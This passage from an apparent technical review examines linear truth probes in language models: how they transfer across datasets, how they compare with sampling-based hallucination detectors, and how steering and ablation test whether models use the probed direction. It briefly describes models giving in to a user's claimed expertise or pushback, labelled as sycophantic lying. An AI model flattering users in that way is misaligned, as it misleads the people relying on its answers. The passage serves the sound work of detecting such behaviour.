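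The probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, which covers sycophancy, the model answers a science or maths question, then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, Ying and colleagues count the new answer as a lie. The label therefore depends on the model's earlier answer, not on the facts. A model might also switch because it treats an expert's opinion as evidence, which wouldn't be lying.

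In the second dataset, Azaria and Mitchell's statements follow the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies here, because the user expects false ones. With these labels, a probe that tracked truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score close to 1. A score of 0.55 means the probes hardly separate true statements from false ones after this prompt, even with the labels reversed.

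Training on all the datasets together gave high scores on every one, including these two. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of truth fails to find it. But it is not a direction for plain truth, because the shared probe has to rank true statements above false ones in most of the datasets and below them after the dishonest-person prompt.

 

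Von Klinski and colleagues' forced-opposite rows have a similar set-up, but a true reply is still labelled "true" when the prompt asks for a false one. Joint training also worked in that study. Activations evidently contain enough information to fit either definition, so the labels determine which one the probe learns.

Ying and colleagues could also predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its weights with those of a probe trained on the target dataset:

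similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Across pairs of datasets, this similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the directions. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test rows. The probe trained on the target dataset classifies those rows almost perfectly, so a probe that agrees with its scores also nearly agrees with the labels. Computing the similarity requires labelled data from the target dataset, so it can't predict transfer to a dataset without labels.

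After the directions that work across many datasets were removed, it was still possible to fit new directions that were accurate on one kind of truth and close to chance on the others. A probe trained only on capitals may therefore combine general and specific directions, and its score on capitals can't show how much each contributes.

The extra training that produces chat models also affects transfer. Probes trained on the factual, logical, definitional and fictional statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B but only 0.62 in the chat version. Researchers who switch from a base model to its chat version should therefore repeat the transfer tests.

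### Supplied answers and the model's own

All the false statements in a paired benchmark are supplied to the model, and many are text that it would almost never generate. After "The capital of France is", a model that has learned the answer gives "Berlin" a tiny probability. When a model generates a wrong answer itself, it has usually assigned that answer a high probability, and a probe that tests whether answers match what the model has learned may classify it as true.

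Generated answers also introduce a shortcut that pairs exclude. Models make most of their mistakes on hard questions, so a probe can score well by detecting that a question is hard. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, ten times each, and gets 90% of the easy answers and 10% of the hard ones right. A score that depends only on whether the question is easy has an AUROC of

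0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

The first term covers comparisons between a right answer to an easy question and a wrong answer to a hard one, and the second covers ties. This score can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, yet it looks like a good detector. It would get 0.5 on a paired benchmark.

Servedio and colleagues removed most of this shortcut. They had Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b answer each question from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, ten times. GPT-4o mini marked the answers against the reference, and they kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on answers to questions from all but one quiz website and tested it on answers to questions from the remaining site. Average accuracy was between 56% and 59%, depending on the model and layer, and choosing a better threshold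 didn't help.

This is a hard test because it leaves out every question that the model reliably gets right. If a model gives the right answer only half the time, its memory of the fact may be too weak for any probe to use. Mistakes by GPT-4o mini would lower the accuracy further. The result therefore shows that the classifier detects errors poorly on questions the model answers inconsistently, but it provides little evidence about errors on other questions.

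### Why sampling methods score near chance on pairs

Sampling methods look for hallucinations by having the model answer the same prompt several times and measuring how much the answers vary. Aiersilan compared the probes with two of them. Self-consistency draws five continuations and measures how many are identical or how similar their meanings are. INSIDE draws ten, takes the final-layer activation at the end of each, and computes

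EigenScore = log det(XXᵀ/D + αI)

X contains the ten activations after subtracting their average, D is the number of coordinates, I is the identity matrix and α is 0.001. If all ten activations are the same, X is zero and the score is 10 × log(0.001) ≈ −69. The score rises as the activations spread out in more directions, which INSIDE treats as a sign of hallucination.

Neither method uses the supplied answer. For the rows "Paris" and "Berlin", the model continues the same prompt, "The capital of France is", so both rows get the same score apart from sampling noise. The true and false rows therefore have the same distribution of scores, and the expected AUROC is 0.5 however well the method measures uncertainty.

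The results fit this. Across the three models and four datasets, the sampling methods scored between 0.425 and 0.541, and between 0.489 and 0.528 on the 78 facts. If the rows were scored at random, the result on 200 true and 200 false rows would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. Aiersilan therefore attributes the gap between probes and sampling methods to the design of the test rather than a weakness of sampling.

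For a fair comparison, a researcher could have the model answer each question, then label those answers and run both kinds of detector on them. If the answers are supplied instead, the researcher could count how many of the model's free continuations agree with the answer in each row. If all ten continuations give "Paris", the Paris row gets ten and the Berlin row gets zero. For questions the model reliably answers correctly, this count should separate the pairs almost perfectly without a probe, so it is a much harder baseline to beat than INSIDE or self-consistency.

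### Detectors on generated answers

Two of the six datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used contain answers that language models had written freely. HaluBench covers questions from several domains, and RAGTruth contains answers based on retrieved documents. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Detector | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT (differences between activations at four layers) | 0.91 | 0.47 |
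| Azaria and Mitchell's design, one layer | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between ten sampled answers) | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On HaluBench, both probes averaged 0.88 across twelve models, so the result doesn't depend on one model. This is good evidence that a probe can learn from generated answers when its training set contains labelled examples of them. But the text-only control scored 0.77, so wording may account for part of the probes' success. Recognising the domain would also help if some domains have more wrong answers than others.

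The paper reports its RAGTruth scores inconsistently. The range given in its conclusion is 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods, but its main table lists 0.39 for one method and 0.78 for a probe that uses the variation in activations across ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 is correct, activation-based methods can work on RAGTruth. RAGTruth labels an answer by whether the retrieved documents support it. An answer can be true but unsupported, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a method failed to detect truth.

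The answers in both datasets were probably not the tested model's own. RAGTruth and HaluBench came out with their labels before Llama-3.3-70B, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't describe labelling new answers for each of their twelve models. If they used the published answers, the tested model was reading text by other models. That text is more realistic than "Berlin", but the probed model may still assign it a low probability. Using those answers would also put the sampling methods at a disadvantage again, since a model's uncertainty about a question is only loosely related to another model's mistakes.

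They did report one direct comparison on HaluEval, where DRIFT scored 0.96 on the supplied answers and 0.62 on freely generated ones. They attribute the drop to clues in the supplied text. Some of the drop may instead occur because a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than implausible answers written by someone else.

Transfer between datasets was mostly poor. DRIFT scored 0.725 when trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench, but 0.560 with the datasets swapped. When trained on RAGTruth, it scored 0.307 on HaluBench, well below chance. These figures are hard to compare with the main results, because a DRIFT probe trained and tested on HaluBench scores 0.804 in this table but 0.915 in the main results.

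*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) studied errors in question answering across several datasets. According to Servedio and colleagues, it found that models encode whether an answer is correct, but that the signal depends on the task and transfers poorly between datasets. Haller and colleagues add that it found some transfer between tasks that need similar skills.

### Why the results disagree

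Bao and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that their probes, trained on simple statements, also work on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on question answering, including TriviaQA answers sampled from the model itself. Servedio and colleagues also used TriviaQA but reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

Differences in design could explain this. Bao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a newer and more capable model than Llama 2 7B or OPT-6.7b, and their negation tests suggest that probes transfer better in more capable models. For the logical tests, they also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, a much weaker standard than being useful as a detector.

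The choice of questions may matter most. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and don't describe restricting the set to questions with both right and wrong answers. Their probes could therefore score higher by detecting which questions the model often gets wrong. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that had both right and wrong answers, so detecting hard questions is of little use there.

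To measure this, a researcher can take each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, compute how often the probe scores a right answer to that question above a wrong one, and average over questions. In the invented example with easy and hard questions, this average would be 0.50, although the overall AUROC is 0.90. A probe trained on paired facts that scored well above 0.5 on this measure would be detecting something about the model's answers and not just about the questions.

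## Testing whether the model uses the direction the probe found

A probe that passes all the transfer tests shows only that the activations contain information about truth, not that the model uses it. Aiersilan acknowledges that probes reveal information that is "present, but not necessarily used", and none of the four detection methods in that study alters an activation to test whether the model uses the information. A direct test is to shift the activation along the probe's direction while the model is running, changing nothing else, and see whether the model's answers change.

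### Pushing a false statement towards true

Marks and Tegmark ran this experiment on LLaMA-2 in the following steps:

1. Fit a probe to one dataset, such as the city statements, and take its direction θ.
2. Scale θ so that adding it to the average false activation μ⁻ gives the same probe score as the average true activation μ⁺, or p(μ⁻ + θ) = p(μ⁺).
3. Write a prompt with two labelled Spanish translations, one TRUE and one FALSE, followed by a new translation and "This statement is:".
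4. If the new statement is false, add θ to the activations at the end of it. If it is true, subtract θ.
5. Record D, the probability of "TRUE" as the next word minus the probability of "FALSE", with and without the shift.

They averaged D over all the true statements, giving D(T), and over all the false ones, giving D(F). The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the gap between these averages that the shift closes:

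NIE(false→true) = [D(F + θ) − D(F)] / [D(T) − D(F)]

NIE(true→false) = [D(T − θ) − D(T)] / [D(F) − D(T)]

Suppose that D averages 0.70 for true statements and −0.50 for false ones, and that adding θ raises the false ones to 0.40. The first NIE is then (0.40 + 0.50)/(0.70 + 0.50) = 0.75. If subtracting θ lowers the true statements to −0.26, the second NIE is (−0.26 − 0.70)/(−0.50 − 0.70) = 0.80. An NIE of 0 means the shift had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The NIE can exceed 1 if the shift overshoots.

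The results from 2023, always measured on Spanish translations, were:

| Training set | Method | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
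| "Likely" texts | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" texts | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, with the city statements, the difference-of-means direction moved the answers about five times as far as the logistic regression direction, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap between their effects on the answers was much smaller in the 70B model.

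Accuracy and causal effect also moved in opposite directions when the training data changed. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish set. But in the 13B model, the NIEs for difference of means fell from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

### Why the better classifier can be the weaker push

Part of the gap between the two methods comes from the scaling rule. In the earlier example with common and rare names, the average true activation was (1, 0) and the average false one was (−1, 0). Difference of means gives a shift of (2, 0), which moves the false average exactly onto the true one. Logistic regression found the direction (0.8, −0.6), which the rule scales to (1.28, −0.96). This shift moves the false average to (0.28, −0.96). That point has the same probe score as the true average, but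 it is only 64% of the way there along the first coordinate, and it has also moved along the second, where true and false statements don't differ on average.

The first figure is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it falls quickly as the angle grows and would be 12% at 70 degrees. A logistic regression probe can therefore have a small NIE partly because its shift is shorter.

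Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed this difference in strength by comparing directions at a fixed side effect. They measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences, and adjusted its strength until that change was the same for every direction. The directions came from one formula:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

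Σ is the within-group covariance matrix from Marks and Tegmark's correction, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the plain difference of means, and a small λ gives a corrected version, which usually classifies better.

They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at ten layers each. In 59 of the 60 combinations of concept, model and layer, the direction that classified best was not the one that changed the model's behaviour most, and the directions that changed behaviour more were closer to the difference of means. So the advantage of difference of means isn't only due to Marks and Tegmark's scaling. However, the comparison didn't include probes fitted by ordinary training, and directions with equal side effects on neutral text may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

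For a paired benchmark, the probe with the highest AUROC is therefore a poor default for intervention. It makes sense to intervene with the difference-of-means direction as well and report both results.

### A causal effect doesn't identify truth

The last row of Marks and Tegmark's results is the most awkward. The "likely" texts are labeled only by how probable their endings are, yet the difference-of-means direction computed from them moved the 13B model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54, much further than the logistic regression probe trained on city statements did.

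Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the Spanish set. The negated translations would be a better test because the two conflict there. A push along a truth direction should still move the answers towards TRUE, while one along a likelihood direction should move them towards FALSE if the model takes the "not" into account after the push.

A similar doubt applies to a test in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, which measured the model's completions instead of its TRUE/FALSE verdicts. After reading false sentences, Llama-3-8B had to complete another sentence about which language a person speaks. Adding three times the difference between the true and false averages to every activation in layer 11 generally made the correct language more likely. The direction therefore affects what the model writes next, which a verdict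 test can't show. But some languages are the correct answer more often than others, so the average difference may contain a component for a common answer such as "French", and adding it could make that answer more likely whoever the sentence is about. Balancing how often each language is the answer would rule out this explanation.

The effect may also be limited to one kind of fact. Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-8B away from truth along directions that work across their datasets and along directions specific to one dataset. The dataset-specific directions changed the model's preference for the right answer substantially more. If a direction is fitted to capitals and tested on other capitals, most of its effect could come from a component specific to capitals. This is a good reason to test on a different topic, as Marks and Tegmark did.

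Comparing the probe's direction with a random one is a minimum check. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction to 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. Going from the strongest push one way to the strongest push the other way changed the result by 9.1 percentage points. The same test changed it by −0.8 points with a random direction of the same length, and by −0.3 with a direction at right angles to the fitted one.

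It also matters to push the model both ways along the direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) pushed small models along a "correctness" direction and found that the effect depended on the size of the push but not on its sign. The few answers that flipped mostly belonged to the same handful of borderline questions. This suggests that the push disturbed the models without making them more or less accurate.

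### Removing a direction

Adding a direction shows whether it can influence the answer. It doesn't show whether the model needs it. To test that, researchers often remove the direction, an operation called ablation:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Here w has length 1, so h′ has no component along w. They conclude that the model relied on the information if it then does worse at its task, and that it didn't if its performance doesn't change.

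According to Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, a model's failure after ablation doesn't prove that the truth information is gone, and unchanged performance doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it. Suppose an activation stores the truth value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new one can use the second coordinate and score as well as the old one did. The model fails if later layers use the first coordinate, even though the activation still contains y. If later layers use the second coordinate instead, the model is unaffected even though it depends on y.

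Jiang trained small sequence models on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a bit string has an odd number of ones, and fitted a new probe after each ablation. Probe accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988 in one case, stayed at 1.000 in another, and also recovered in all the other cases Jiang checked.

A stricter method removes the probe's direction, fits a new probe to what is left, removes that one too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Researchers call this iterative nullspace projection. Jiang then deleted all the collected directions at once in the running model and compared the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. Damage here means the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears:

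| Task and model | Directions deleted | Probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Mamba-2 (128 coordinates) | 66 on average | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Odd or even, Pythia-160M (768 coordinates) | 140 on average | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Bracket depth, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Jiang reports that removing a single direction lowered performance by at most 4.9% on the odd-or-even task and a permutation task. An appendix gives 19% and 32% for two of these models, so the exact contrast is uncertain. The random comparison is necessary because deleting any third of the coordinates does a lot of damage, as the last row shows.

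These models are tiny and their tasks don't involve factual truth, but the algebra of the two-coordinate example applies to any activation. It also weakens some published null results. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied a direction associated with models giving in to a user's pushback. In Qwen-1.5B, the probe scored 0.632, significantly better than with shuffled labels, but ablating its direction changed nothing. The paper concludes that a significant probe needn't reflect anything the model uses. That is true in general, but the ablation doesn't show it for Qwen-1.5B unless a new probe trained on the ablated activations also fails.

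A small paired benchmark makes the stricter method misleading in another way. Logistic regression combines the training activations to form its weights, so each round removes one dimension of the space they span. With 156 distinct rows, nothing is left to fit after at most 156 rounds, and the next probe will be at chance even if the remaining dimensions would still separate true from false for new facts. The researcher therefore has to confirm the erasure by fitting a probe to facts that were not used to choose the directions. For a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, that probably requires thousands of statements, as in CounterFact.

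### How large an ablation is

Ablation by the formula above also sets the coordinate along w to zero, and zero may be an unusual value. Ahmad and colleagues express any replacement value v as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

For each pair, m is the midpoint between the coordinate's values on the true and false statements, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own value. A dose of +1 leaves the statement's value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements' values, and −1 gives the statement its partner's value.

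Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 3. Setting the activation to zero gives the true statement a dose of 2 × 3/(−4) = −1.5, which is more than a full swap. It gives the false statement a dose of 2 × 3/4 = +1.5, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. So an experiment meant to delete the neuron's information would make both statements look more false than the false one did originally.

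Replacing the value with the dataset's average gives a dose near 0 for this pair if the average is near 3. But when the two values of a pair are close, Δ is small and the dose can be very large. Ahmad and colleagues found doses of up to 5.1 in either direction. Taking the value from a randomly chosen statement gives about +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true.

The dose matters because other parts of the model respond to it. When researchers disable an important component, others often seem to compensate, which the literature calls self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this response was already there. In Llama-3-8B, swapping the value of one neuron with its partner's cut the combined lead of the right verdicts over the wrong ones from 7.78 to 3.67. Some later components, which they call counterweights, push against that neuron even in the undisturbed model.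 A component's contribution to the right verdict follows a line,

contribution = own + γ × dose

where γ is negative for a counterweight. With own = 0.1 and γ = −0.3, the contribution is −0.2 before any intervention, 0.1 at a dose of 0, and 0.4 at a dose of −1. The component would seem to "repair" the model by 0.3 in one experiment and by 0.6 in another, although its behaviour follows the same rule in both.

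Of the 81 later components examined in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between fairly well. The evidence covers only one true/false task, doses between −1 and +1, and components chosen because their output visibly favours words such as "true" or "wrong", so it doesn't rule out real self-repair elsewhere.

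If researchers don't know how much an ablation changes the model's activations, a truth direction can look more or less important than it is. Paired facts let them set the size of that change exactly, because every statement has a partner.

### What to run on a paired benchmark

The researcher should first check that the intervention can affect the model's verdict. For Llama, the linear probe on the 78 facts did best at layer 32, the last layer. No attention follows it, so a change at the answer token there can't affect the verdict at the end of the prompt, and the NIE would be zero whatever the direction encodes. The researcher should use validation facts to pick an earlier layer.

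The next step is to fit two directions on the training facts, one by difference of means and one by logistic regression. The test then shifts the model's activations along each direction, towards true and towards false and at several strengths, as the model judges true and false statements from another topic. Random directions and a direction fitted to likelihood serve as controls, with their shifts scaled to have the same side effect on neutral text. Asking for the verdict in other words, such as "correct" and "wrong", helps check whether the direction merely promotes the word "TRUE". If the question is whether the model needs the information, the test should also include the repeated erasure.

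| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Adding the direction moves answers towards TRUE, subtracting it moves them towards FALSE, and random directions do neither | The direction overlaps with something that influences the model's verdicts |
| The likelihood direction works equally well | The effect doesn't distinguish truth from likelihood, so repeat the test on negated statements |
| Adding and subtracting have the same effect | The push disturbs the model in general |
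| Neither has any effect | This direction has no detectable influence at this layer, token and strength, but the model may use truth information in another form |
| Removing one direction changes the answers, or doesn't, and a new probe still works | Nothing about whether the model needs the information |
| After full erasure, a new probe fails and the answers get much worse than after random deletions | The model needs something in the deleted directions |
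| After full erasure, a new probe fails but the answers stay correct | The model doesn't need linearly readable truth information at this layer and token |

Even the last result doesn't rule out other ways for the model to get information about truth. The activation may still encode truth nonlinearly, and the tokens at the end of the prompt can attend to "France" and "Paris" without going through the token where the researcher applied the erasure.
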